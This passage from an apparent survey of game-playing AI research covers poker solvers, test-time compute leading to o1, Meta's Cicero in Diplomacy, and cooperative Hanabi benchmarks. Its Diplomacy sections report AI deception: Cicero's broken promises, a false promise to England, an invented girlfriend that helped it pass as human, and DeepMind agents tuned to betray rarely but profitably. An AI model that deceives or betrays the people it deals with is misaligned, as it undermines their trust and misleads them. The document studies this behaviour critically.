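In the first round, a random opponent folds half the time, so bluffing does better than checking and the program switches to bluffing with every jack. Meanwhile, the second player learns that calling does better than folding, even with a queen. Every bluff in the second round therefore loses 2 chips, and in the third round the program bluffs much less. Over many rounds, without any built-in concept of bluffing, the program's average bluffing rate settles at a level the opponent can't exploit.

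Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the player's overall regret can't exceed the sum of the separate regrets, and that it shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. Running the program four times as long therefore halves the guaranteed maximum error. They used the method on a simplified version of limit hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed. The simplified game had 1.65 trillion states, about 100 times more than earlier methods could handle, and two billion rounds took less than 14 days on four processors.

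### Claudico, Libratus and Pluribus

In 2015 four professionals played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon. Claudico lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands, according to Brown's *RL for LLMs*, slides for a 2026 Stanford course. The big blind is a forced bet at the start of each hand, and players use it as a unit for wins and losses.

In Stanford CS25's *Strategic Games*, a lecture he gave before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, Brown recalled that his team sometimes trained its programs for two months on thousands of processors. During a match, the program looked up its moves almost instantly, while a professional might think for five minutes about a difficult decision. Brown wanted to know what would happen if the program also took time to think before it acted.

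Doing this is harder in poker than in chess. A chess program can analyse a position without using the moves that led to it. In poker, the meaning of a bet depends on which other hands the player would have bet with. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player chooses secretly before the second player responds. If the first player's program looks one move ahead and models the opponent as picking at random, all three choices score zero on average. The program might then always play rock, and a real opponent would soon switch to paper.

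*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes how their next program, Libratus, got around this. It first used regret minimisation to compute a "blueprint" strategy for a simplified game that grouped similar hands and bet sizes. For example, it sorted 2.4 billion possible hands in the last betting round into 1.25 million groups. Then, during a match, it solved the rest of the game (the subgame) again in much more detail.

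To keep the new solution safe, Libratus let its imagined opponent choose, for each possible hand, between playing on in the detailed subgame and taking a payment equal to the hand's estimated value under the blueprint. If a new strategy let the opponent win more than that payment with some hand, the opponent would play on, so the solving process favored strategies that prevented this. If an opponent bet an amount that the blueprint didn't cover, such as $150 when it included only $100 and $200, Libratus solved a new subgame with that bet included. Overnight, it computed responses to bets that the professionals had used often and that its blueprint handled worst.

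Brown and Sandholm tested the safeguard in three smaller poker games by calculating how much each strategy would lose to the opponent best able to exploit it. Solving subgames without the safeguard reduced this loss from 91 to 6 thousandths of a big blind per hand in one game, but raised it from 41 to 397 in another. With the safeguard, the loss fell by more than three quarters in all three games. The blueprint alone lost to their previous program, Baby Tartanian8, by a statistically insignificant margin, while the version with full subgame solving clearly beat it.

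Libratus played four professionals in January 2017 and finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. Pluribus followed in 2019 with six players at the table. Solving to the end of the game during play would have taken too long with that many players, so Pluribus looked only a few moves ahead. Where its search stopped, it assumed each player could choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand. One was the blueprint, a strategy computed before play, and the others were versions of it that leaned towards folding, calling or raising. An unbalanced strategy, like always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors, then scored badly because at least one of the four could exploit it.

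| | Claudico, 2015 | Libratus, 2017 | Pluribus, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 4 professionals, one at a time | 4 professionals, one at a time | 13 professionals, five at a time |
| Hands | 80,000 | 120,000 | 10,000 |
| Big blinds won per 100 hands | −9.1 | +14.7 | +4.8 |
| Computing beforehand | Up to two months on thousands of processors | About 15 million core hours | 12,400 core hours |
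| Computing during play | Almost none | 1,400 cores | 28 cores |

A core hour is one processor core running for an hour. The figures for Libratus come from Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019). *Communications of the ACM* reports about 25 million core hours for Libratus, but that total includes the match and the overnight learning.

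The evidence is stronger for Libratus than for Pluribus. Pluribus's margin of 4.8 had a standard error of 2.5, even after Brown and Sandholm used a statistical technique to remove much of the luck. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, and the program won by 3.2 with a standard error of 1.5. Both results narrowly pass the usual test for statistical significance.

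Pluribus took about 1/1,200 as much computing to prepare as Libratus, though it played a larger game. Brown said in the Stanford lecture that someone could have built it 20 years earlier if they had known how. This is in tension with Sutton's essay, which gives cheaper computing as the ultimate reason for progress. Search succeeded, as Sutton would have predicted, but for much of that time researchers lacked the right algorithm.

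### What search was worth

Before the 2017 match, Brown measured the value of search in a medium-sized poker game. Making the precomputed strategy 100 times more detailed roughly halved its worst-case loss, while adding search cut the loss about sevenfold. He extended the first trend and estimated that a program without search would need to be about 100,000 times larger to do as well, though his rounded figures imply closer to 400,000. He had made his programs about 100 times larger in the first three or four years of his doctorate, and he said this result reduced all that work to a footnote.

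He found a similar ratio for Go. AlphaGo Zero has an Elo rating of about 5,200 with search and about 3,000 without it, while the best humans are rated around 3,600. As a rule of thumb, doubling the network's size and training adds 120 points. Closing a gap of roughly 2,000 points this way would take about 17 doublings, which means scaling both up by a factor of about 130,000.

In a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown added Diplomacy and the cooperative card game Hanabi. He said that letting the program think before acting was worth a factor of between 1,000 and 100,000 in these two games and in poker. This is the best evidence for the view that the particular game matters little. One of the four games has perfect information, one is built on bluffing, one on pure cooperation and one on negotiation, and a researcher could have learned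 the value of search from any of them.

Poker researchers took a long time to learn this, partly because of how they competed. Brown told his Stanford audience that everyone was thinking about winning the next Annual Computer Poker Competition, which limited the computing a program could use during play. Teams therefore competed by making their precomputed strategies larger. He also said that poker research had grown out of game theory rather than chess, that search made experiments slow and expensive, and, most importantly in his view, that few people expected search to help so much. Still, the contest rules steered research, as McCarthy complained tournament rules had done in chess.

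### From poker to o1

In the 2023 podcast, Brown pointed out that AI companies were spending more and more on training language models, while the cost of producing an answer stayed fixed. Poker and Go programs had improved greatly with extra computation during play, but each used a method specific to its game. He said a truly general way to use that extra computation would "unlock a lot of potential".

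Test-time compute is the computation a system uses while deciding or answering. Early attempts to use more of it with language models were simple. One was to ask a model to write out its reasoning step by step (a chain of thought), and another was to generate many answers and choose the most common one. According to Brown's 2026 slides, this kind of voting raised the score of Google's Minerva model on a set of maths problems from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the gains stopped before 100 answers.

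OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, instead learned through reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI has published little about the training, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained a similar model, R1-Zero. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts. Training then made it more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above the group's average, and less likely to produce attempts like the rest. Its answers grew longer as its accuracy rose. According to Brown, o1 worked for seconds and its successor o3 for minutes, while the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad worked for hours. By 2026, systems that call a model repeatedly could work on a task for days or weeks.

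Brown presents the work from the poker competitions to current models as one continuous line, and his slides end with a quotation from Sutton. He was making this argument before o1 existed, so he can't have invented the connection afterwards. But only the idea of spending more computation on each decision carried over from poker. R1-Zero keeps no table of regrets and solves no subgames, and one of the Latent Space interviewers noted that DeepSeek hadn't found Monte Carlo tree search very useful either.

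Brown also gives others much of the credit. In late 2021, he told Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that highly capable AI was far off because nobody knew how to make language models reason in a general way. Sutskever agreed that such a method was necessary but thought it might not be that hard. Brown now says he overestimated how long it would take. He later learned that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on reinforcement learning for this purpose. Many of them cared less about test-time compute than about getting more out of limited training data. By October or November 2023, Brown was convinced the approach worked.

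The timing of o1 depended more on language models than on games. Brown told Latent Space that the same approach would have gained almost nothing with GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, because a model needs a certain level of ability before thinking longer helps. He said a pigeon wouldn't get better at chess if it thought for a thousand years. So even if poker researchers had discovered the value of search a decade earlier, they could not have built o1 much sooner.

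### General reasoning or better game programs

Brown has since lost interest in building systems for particular games. His poker programs work by listing every hand a player could have and assigning each a probability. There are 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em, where each player has two hidden cards, and 270,725 in Omaha, a form of poker with four. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and there are about 10^33 possible arrangements, which is far too many to list.

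Researchers could develop new techniques for such games, but Brown doubts that these would lead to progress in other areas. Extending the poker methods to Stratego or the card game Magic: The Gathering, for example, wouldn't produce a system that excels at competitive programming. He would rather improve general reasoning until a model can play Magic at a superhuman level without special preparation. For the same reason, he was reluctant to test OpenAI's models on Pokémon with extra software to help them play. He thought it was fine for a model to do badly on a test until its general abilities improved.

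This claim is narrower than saying that the choice of game doesn't matter. Brown and Sandholm wrote in 2017 that Libratus's techniques were not specific to poker. They do apply to other situations with hidden information, and a company Sandholm founded has licensed such techniques for defence work. But Brown now sees them as a dead end for general-purpose AI, and values the broader lesson about thinking time.

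### Where self-play stops being enough

Self-play, the other method that succeeded in games, has been harder to generalise. Brown told Latent Space that people expect it to be the next step because language models have so far followed a similar path to AlphaGo. They learn from internet text as AlphaGo learned from human games, and the extra thinking time of reasoning models corresponds to AlphaGo's search. They don't yet have an equivalent of the self-play that took AlphaGo's successors far beyond human level.

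He thinks the comparison fails because Go is a two-player zero-sum game, where self-play leads towards an equilibrium strategy and a player needs nothing better. In poker, it is less clear that an equilibrium strategy is enough. It will beat a weak player, but an expert who notices that this opponent folds too often can win much more by bluffing constantly. Humans can spot such habits within a dozen hands, while the programs of the mid-2010s needed about 10,000. Developers chose the equilibrium strategy partly because self-play produced it.

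Outside games like poker, there may be no obvious contest to win. Suppose one copy of a model sets maths problems and another tries to solve them, with each scoring when the other fails. The first could win by asking for the product of two 30-digit numbers every time. These problems would be hard, but solving them would teach the second copy very little mathematics. Someone still has to decide which problems are worth solving, because the rules of a zero-sum game don't determine that.

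Self-play's limits in negotiation weaken the case for treating games as interchangeable. Chess, Go and two-player poker made self-play look like a general route to superhuman ability because all three are two-player zero-sum games. Researchers who had started with negotiation would have run into those limits much earlier. Search, by contrast, seems to help in every kind of game.

### Steering towards general methods

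Brown's story can also be used to argue that games do steer research. If poker taught him the value of test-time compute and he took that lesson to OpenAI, then a benchmark game steered a leading lab towards building models that think for longer, though not models that deceive.

Reasoning models would probably exist without poker, though it is hard to say how much poker contributed to them. Researchers would have learned much the same lesson from Go, and AlphaGo Zero's results without search appeared in 2017. OpenAI had begun working on reasoning before Brown arrived, and chain-of-thought prompting came from research on language models. Poker probably made Brown, an influential researcher, more confident in the idea, and he may have helped OpenAI pursue it sooner.

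Brown believes that benchmarks can hold research back. When Latent Space asked whether anything today resembles the poker competition's old limits on computing, he answered "Absolutely" and cited the popularity of tests with very difficult questions that are easy to grade. These tests leave out vaguer tasks that people care about, because grading those is harder and costs more.

A general method can also be more dangerous than skill at one game. Bluffing at the right frequency is useful mainly at a card table, but a model that gets better at everything when it thinks for longer also gets better at harmful tasks. Brown warns in his slides that safety evaluations usually spend less than $100 on computation per test, while a government could easily spend $10 million on an attack. A lab that chose its games only to avoid teaching deception would miss this risk.

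## The view that negotiation games taught machines to deceive: Diplomacy

Unlike poker programs, which bluff through the size of their bets, Diplomacy players negotiate in words, and they often win by gaining someone's trust and later betraying it. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) argues that games like this teach AI systems to deceive. Its main example is Cicero, which Meta entered in an online Diplomacy league in 2022. Meta had tried to make Cicero honest, but the paper concludes that it became "an expert liar". If the paper is right, Meta chose a game to study cooperation and ended up with a system that deceives people.

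### How Diplomacy works

In Diplomacy, seven players command the armies and fleets of Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey on a map of Europe. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. A player who controls 18 centres wins outright.

All units are equally strong, so players need allies to make much progress. In *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, Bachrach and Kramár (2022) give the example of a red unit in Burgundy and a blue unit in Gascony that both try to enter Paris. Neither gets in. If a second red unit in Picardy supports the one in Burgundy, red takes Paris by two to one. The supporting unit can also belong to another player.

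Before each set of moves, the players talk privately in pairs, and no rule holds them to their promises. Everyone then submits orders simultaneously, so a player discovers an ally's broken promise too late to respond that turn.

Most games end without an outright winner. In Meta's league, play stopped after eight game years, and players split the points in proportion to the square of the number of centres they held. If five surviving players hold 12, 8, 7, 4 and 3 centres, the leader gets 144/282 of the points, or 51%. Taking one centre from the runner-up would raise that to 58%, even if the runner-up had been a loyal ally all game. But two players can also both gain at the expense of a third, as in six-player poker.

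### Why researchers moved on from poker

Meta and DeepMind both chose Diplomacy because the earlier benchmark games left out cooperation. In DeepMind's paper, *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) wrote that most research on games dealt with two fully opposed players, which makes the mathematics easier but leaves no room for alliances. Diplomacy is also far larger than chess, since a player can choose among 10^21 to 10^64 combinations of orders each turn.

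Meta's researchers had already found that self-play had limits in a version of Diplomacy without talking. Their self-play program was superhuman in the two-player game but did poorly in games with several humans, whose habits it didn't share. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that this weakness didn't show up in six-player poker because poker gives players few chances to cooperate.

Neither lab said it wanted to make AI better at deception. In Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*, Brown said that cooperation, trust and negotiation in natural language set Diplomacy apart. DeepMind wanted to study broken promises mainly to find out what keeps agents honest.

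### How Cicero chose its moves

Cicero began each turn by predicting what everyone else would do. It used an imitation model, a neural network trained on human games to predict a player's orders from the board and the conversation so far. Imitation alone is unreliable because the network can pick up chance associations between words and moves, so Cicero combined it with a planning method called piKL, which assumes that players want a high score but also tend to act as people usually do.

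For each possible action *a*, piKL starts with the probability *τ*(*a*) that the imitation model gives it. It then raises or lowers that probability according to *Q*(*a*), the score the player can expect from the action:

new probability of *a* is proportional to *τ*(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*).

The number *λ* sets how closely the prediction follows human habits. Suppose the imitation model gives England a 90% chance of keeping a promise and a 10% chance of attacking, and attacking would raise England's expected share of the points from 0.20 to 0.30. The chance of an attack then rises to 23% if *λ* = 0.1 and to 94% if *λ* = 0.02. Because each player's best action depends on the others', piKL repeats the calculation many times and averages the results.

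This also protected Cicero against other people's lies. The planner took into account whether the sender of a message would gain by doing something other than what they said, although Cicero had no lie detector. Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which Cicero, playing France, offers England a truce. If England agrees, Cicero predicts that England will retreat and moves its own forces away. If England replies with hostility, Cicero predicts an attack and keeps its defences in place. If England agrees on condition that Cicero abandon two valuable positions, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies where they are.

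Cicero chose its own move by a similar rule. It picked the action with the highest value of

expected score + *λ* × log *τ*(*a*),

where *λ* was only 0.003. The second term favours moves that a person would be likely to make after such a conversation, so it gives promises some weight, but very little. If people in that position kept their promise nine times as often as they attacked, an attack would need to gain less than 0.7 points out of 100 for Cicero to prefer it. The planner also didn't consider how breaking a promise would affect its relationship with that player later in the game.

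### How Cicero chose its words

Cicero's messages came from a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Meta trained it on internet text and then on messages from human Diplomacy games. To connect its words with its plans, Cicero gave the model an "intent", which listed the moves Cicero planned to make that turn and moves for the player it was addressing. For the other player, Cicero chose the moves that would help it most among those the player seemed reasonably likely to make. For example, if the intent had Italy supporting Cicero's attack on Bulgaria, the model might ask Italy for that support.

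The model needed to learn from human messages labelled with intents, but human players lie. Suppose the player controlling Germany promises to move to Sweden and then attacks Norway. If the message were labelled with the attack on Norway, the model would learn to promise a move to Sweden when it planned to attack Norway. Meta instead used a program to estimate which moves the message itself implied, and used those as the label.

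Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) report in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that, to train the labelling program, they estimated how likely each turn was to provoke a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" and removed the 5% most likely to do so. Park and colleagues describe this as training Cicero on a truthful subset of the data, but that subset was used to train the labelling program. The language model still learned from the liars' messages, with labels that matched what the messages said rather than the later betrayal.

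Diplomacy experts then rated messages from 126 game situations. They found that 93% were consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 76% for a model that saw only the conversation. Before sending a message, Cicero also ran it through several filters:

- Sixteen classifiers looked for nonsense and rejected 53% of messages in the tournament games.
- Another filter rejected messages that made Cicero's planned move seem less likely. It removed about 19% of messages in live games.
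- A third filter compared eight possible messages by how well Cicero's plan would work after the other player had read each one. If the differences were large enough, it dropped the worst three.

The last filter was meant to stop Cicero from revealing its attacks. Brown and colleagues compare revealing an attack to announcing rock in advance in rock-paper-scissors. The filter assumed that the recipient didn't know Cicero's plan and favoured messages that led the recipient to act in Cicero's interest. Meta thus tried to prevent false statements about Cicero's moves while rewarding Cicero for withholding them when that helped it.

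### Forty games against people

Cicero played 40 games between August and October 2022 in a league with five-minute negotiation periods. It averaged 25.8% of the points, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. It came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games, and it won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

The website told users that it took part in AI research, but the players didn't know that Cicero was in their games. Meta wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human. It also feared that people would single Cicero out, since players in an earlier experiment had tried to identify a bot to attack it. One player said in a chat after a game that they suspected Cicero was a bot, but nobody exposed it during the league. Meta told all the players about Cicero afterwards.

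### DeepMind's contract-breakers

DeepMind's agents communicated only by exchanging formal contracts about the coming turn, such as an agreement not to attack each other or an exact list of moves for both sides. Each agent simulated the next turn under various deals and looked for one that benefited both sides. Agents that could make binding contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as otherwise identical agents that couldn't communicate.

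Kramár and colleagues then added agents that could break their contracts. One type assumed that its partner would keep the agreement and chose its own best move accordingly. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word. Diplomacy's rules made breaking agreements an advantage, even for an agent that didn't use language and hadn't been trained on human lies.

Retaliation changed this. The researchers built agents that, once a partner had broken a contract, chose moves to maximise their own chance of winning minus the partner's. When most players retaliated this way, habitual contract-breakers won less often than the other players.

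A more careful contract-breaker still did slightly better than the agents that retaliated. It broke a contract only when it had a lot to gain and the other players were too weak to hit back, and the researchers tuned both thresholds over many games. The tuned agent kept at least 99.7% of its contracts. It typically broke one about four fifths of the way through a game, and it won 53% of the games in which it did so. Some people play in a similar way, keeping their promises until one decisive betrayal.

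The experiment shows that an agent can keep nearly all its promises and still profit from a few betrayals, so a low rate of broken promises is weak evidence that an agent is trustworthy. The researchers programmed these agents to consider breaking contracts, so the experiment doesn't show that deception appears on its own.

### Broken promises in the game logs

Park and colleagues looked for deception in the records of Cicero's games. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Their definition concerns behaviour, so it doesn't depend on whether a program has beliefs or intentions.

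Park and colleagues' strongest example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would help defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Because Cicero had agreed to the attack before it reassured England, the researchers argue that it can't simply have changed its plans.

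They also found that Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of troops and soon afterwards suggested that Germany join it in attacking England. In another game Cicero, as Austria, broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the human playing Russia asked why, Cicero said it had expected Russia to betray it.

The last example is a message unrelated to strategy. After Cicero's servers were down for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that this reply may have helped Cicero by making it seem human.

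These examples contradict the claim by one of Cicero's developers that it would "never intentionally backstab" other players. The *Science* paper more carefully called Cicero "largely honest and helpful" and acknowledged that some of its messages contradicted its plans. Park and colleagues go too far when they accuse Meta of persuading the journal to publish a falsehood about an honest AI, but they are right that the paper left out these betrayals. Their examples can't show how common such behaviour was or whether Cicero deceived people more than human players do.

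### Cicero compared with human players

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They ran 24 games with two to four humans in each and copies of Cicero in the other seats. They recruited the humans from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 per game and told them in advance that they would face a computer. Before each round of talks, the humans entered their planned moves. They also marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or false.

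A program then extracted promises and suggestions from the messages. It counted a broken commitment when a player didn't make a promised move, and successful persuasion when a player adopted a suggestion that hadn't been in their original plan.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Broken commitments as a share of messages | Success rate of persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
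| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.57% | 7.0% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero is less deceptive and less persuasive than people. The evidence on persuasion is fairly good, since humans persuaded other human players about twice as often as Cicero did. This may be partly because players knew a bot was in the game. They could usually identify Cicero by the end and may have given its suggestions less weight. Players in Meta's league were not told about the bot.

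The evidence on deception is weaker. Cicero's deception rate is low partly because it sent so many messages. In exchanges between humans and Cicero, the detection program counted 63 broken commitments by humans and 53 by Cicero, a small difference. Only about half of the cases the program flagged were real, and it missed nearly three in ten real cases. It also couldn't detect a false promise of a general alliance, because it looked only for specific moves.

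Such a count may miss many lies. The human players marked 318 of their own messages as lies, while the program flagged 98 broken commitments by humans. Cicero couldn't label its own messages, so there is no corresponding count of its lies. The recipients' judgements aren't a reliable substitute. Players suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages and 7.1% of other people's, but they correctly identified only five lies by other humans.

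Cicero's main advantage was its choice of moves. A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, though this overstates its skill because copies filled 99 of the 168 seats. A fairer comparison is between humans and Cicero playing the same country. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres and humans with 1.0. As France, the averages were much closer, at 7.7 for Cicero and 6.7 for humans.

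The researchers also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three of the seven copies could send messages. Messages only about game actions helped most, but they gained a copy an average of 0.2 centres, which was indistinguishable from zero. Playing France instead of Russia gained it 2.8 centres. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in an article from the Information Sciences Institute that Cicero is good because it "knows what moves to make". That fits the results, although games among copies can't show what would happen to a silent player against humans, who might all decide to attack it.

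### False statements and changed plans

Most of Cicero's broken promises probably began as accurate descriptions of its plan, though it also made false statements. It recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and at the deadline it played the latest version. It could promise England support, receive a better offer from Germany and attack England a minute later. Nothing in the system required it to warn England, and the filter against revealing attacks made a warning less likely. The agreement to keep an area free of troops, followed by the proposal to attack England, fits this pattern.

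The promise to defend the North Sea is harder to explain this way, because the plan to attack came first. The promise may have fallen outside Meta's safeguards, which applied to Cicero's own move in the current turn, because it concerned what Cicero would do if someone invaded later. Cicero's intents for later turns came from a model that imitated people, who sometimes make such promises insincerely. The logs that Park and colleagues quote include messages and moves but not the plan behind each message, so they don't show whether this explanation is right. Either way, the message gave England a false belief that benefited Cicero.

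Some messages also contradicted Cicero's plan at the moment it sent them. When Meta checked 1,013 messages from an early version, 20 didn't match the intended move. The filter caught 65% of such mismatches and also removed about a quarter of the other messages. If the final version made errors at the same rate, a little under 1% of the 5,277 messages it sent in the league would have misstated its plan. That is about 50 messages, or slightly more than one per game. Most of these were probably mistakes by a small language model rather than part of a strategy.

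Cicero's girlfriend was the same kind of invention. The model made up details about its personal life because human players often chat about theirs. Brown and colleagues knew this and blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce it. The story didn't serve any plan of Cicero's. But Meta wanted players to believe that Cicero was human and chose not to correct them, and the story supported that false belief.

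Brown told Latent Space in 2025 that Cicero would also sometimes deny having written an earlier message when players referred to it, and accuse them of lying, even though the message was still visible in the chat. People assumed they were dealing with someone tired or drunk. The denials could only hurt Cicero, so they don't count as deception if deception has to serve the deceiver's goal.

In the same interview, one of the hosts asked Brown how he saw this research now that labs prefer to say they don't work on persuasion. Brown replied that many people in AI safety had been happy with Cicero because it was "a very controllable system". Its language model followed a concrete plan that people could inspect, and several researchers, whom he didn't name, had told him this might be a good way to make AI systems safe.

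Brown has a point, because a developer who can read the planned attack on England knows what the system is about to do, whatever it writes to England. This protects the developer, but the person on the other side of the conversation sees only the messages. A fraudster could also find this control useful. Brown and colleagues acknowledged the risk in 2022, writing that people could use such technology to teach someone a skill or to cheat them out of money. They called for more research on safeguards before anyone used it outside games.

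### Choosing what to train on

Park and colleagues want independent oversight of research on dangerous capabilities such as deception, but they don't call for an end to research on games. They suggest that an ethics board could have asked whether Diplomacy was the right game for Cicero, and that Meta could have used a collaborative game to study cooperation. They also advise developers to consider whether a training task selects for "anti-social versus pro-social behavior", because systems trained by reinforcement learning in competitive games tend to become deceptive.

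An earlier Meta program fits that explanation better than Cicero. In 2017, Meta's researchers trained a program to bargain over a set of items. It learned to feign interest in items it didn't want so that it could later pretend to concede them. Its developers wrote that it had learned to deceive without anyone designing it to. With Cicero, Meta left messages out of the self-play training because simulating whole conversations would have taken too much computation, so winning never directly reinforced a lie. Cicero learned its language from human players, while the betrayals came from a planner that chose moves to gain points.

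The choice of game still mattered, since a planner seeking points in a purely cooperative game would have had no reason to abandon an ally. But such a game would also have removed the problem both labs were interested in, how to cooperate with someone who may not keep their word. Brown and colleagues discuss cooperative tests, such as the card game Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked, and cite other researchers who argue that perfectly matching interests are rare in real life.

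When Park was telling reporters in 2024 that Cicero had become "a master of deception", Meta responded that it had trained its models only to play Diplomacy (The Washington Times, 2024). Park and colleagues had already rejected this defence in their paper because they believe that abilities developed for a game can later end up in other products.

Meta could also have reduced the incentive to betray without giving up Diplomacy. Players in its league couldn't see each other's usernames, so nobody could carry a grudge or a good reputation into the next game. Kramár and colleagues suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or a reputation system, would reward honesty more. Other researchers have since changed the scoring in a variant called Welfare Diplomacy.

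## The view that labs should choose cooperative games

Another response to the worry about deception is to choose games in which players do better by working together. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at DeepMind, made the fullest case for this in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They point out that many of the most celebrated results in games came from games of pure conflict: backgammon, chess, Go, two-player poker and the video game StarCraft. Such games "provide no opportunity for the agents to learn how to cooperate".

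They stop short of saying that the field practised the wrong skills. They think research should not focus too much on rivalry, but they credit poker research with producing counterfactual regret minimisation, which other researchers later adapted to mixed-motive games. They also thought that the field was already turning towards cooperation and that early work on Diplomacy was part of that turn.

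Dafoe and colleagues base part of their case on a count of the simplest possible games. If two players have two options each, there are four outcomes, which each player can rank in 24 ways. That makes 576 pairs of rankings, or 144 different games if those that differ only in the order of the options count as one. Only six of the 144 are games of pure conflict, where one player's ranking is the exact reverse of the other's. This is weak evidence about real life, because some kinds of game may come up far more often than others. Dafoe and colleagues offer only their belief that pure conflict is rare in real life too.

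They also used keywords to classify the multi-agent research that different fields cite. Around 10–15% of these citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. Keywords are only a rough guide to what a paper studies, though, and even in machine learning most of the citations went to other work.

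In a 2021 comment in *Nature*, Dafoe and five co-authors argued that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, and they called for more work on cooperative games (University of Waterloo, *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature*, 2021). General-purpose language models now offer a way to test this prediction.

### Hanabi

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the card game Hanabi as a benchmark. The players form a team with a single score. They hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and the team must play each colour in order from 1 to 5. Each card played correctly earns a point, for a maximum of 25.

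On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one or give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out all the matching cards in a teammate's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and each discard recovers one. The game ends if the team makes three wrong plays.

Players get too few hints to describe every card, so each hint has to convey more than its literal meaning. If a player learns that one of their cards is red, they still need to know whether to play it or keep it. Teams solve this with conventions, such as always playing any card that a hint identifies.

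Self-play is very good at producing conventions, but many are arbitrary. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 programs with the leading method of the time. The programs averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 when paired with each other. In one pair, the first program hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and the second took it to mean "play your second card".

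In Hanabi, two excellent strategies can be disastrous together. This problem doesn't arise in two-player zero-sum games, where equilibrium strategies are interchangeable. Two poker programs that each learned a different equilibrium strategy are still in equilibrium when they play each other.

### Learning to play with strangers

Hu and colleagues illustrate their solution with a game that has ten levers. Two strangers each pull one and earn points only if they choose the same lever. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine. It earns 1 point with a copy of itself, but only about 0.11 on average with a partner that settled on one of the nine separately. Two strangers who both see this problem will pull the tenth lever and earn 0.9.

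Their training method, Other-Play, looks for the strategy *π* with the highest value of

average over *φ* of *J*(*π*₁, *φ*(*π*₂)).

Here *π*₁ and *π*₂ are the two players' parts of the strategy, *J* is the team's expected score, and *φ* relabels things that are interchangeable under the rules. In the lever game, *φ* shuffles the nine equal levers. In Hanabi it shuffles the colours, so a hint that one player gives as "red" may reach the other as "blue". A code that gives red a special meaning then fails during training, and the program learns not to use it.

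Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, got even better results by raising one setting of a standard algorithm, which controls how strongly training rewards a program for keeping its choices random. A partner who often acts at random can't be relied on to follow a secret code, so training favours moves that make sense without one. After training, the program always plays its most likely move.

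| Training method, two players | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play (Hu and colleagues) | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, also learning to predict which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All of these combined | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Standard algorithm, little randomness (Forkel and colleagues) | 24.51 | 15.45 |
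| Standard algorithm, more randomness | 24.48 | 24.45 |

The effect was even larger with more than two players. In five-player games with little randomness, teams of programs that had trained together averaged 24.09, while mixed teams averaged 0.32. With more randomness, the averages were 23.32 and 21.27. But in Yokai, another cooperative game, the method closed the gap only with so much randomness that the programs could no longer learn to play well.

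These "strangers" had a lot in common, since they all learned by the same method. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) compared 11 versions of Other-Play in Yokai, varying the code as different teams of programmers might. Programs scored an average of 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so small technical differences hardly mattered.

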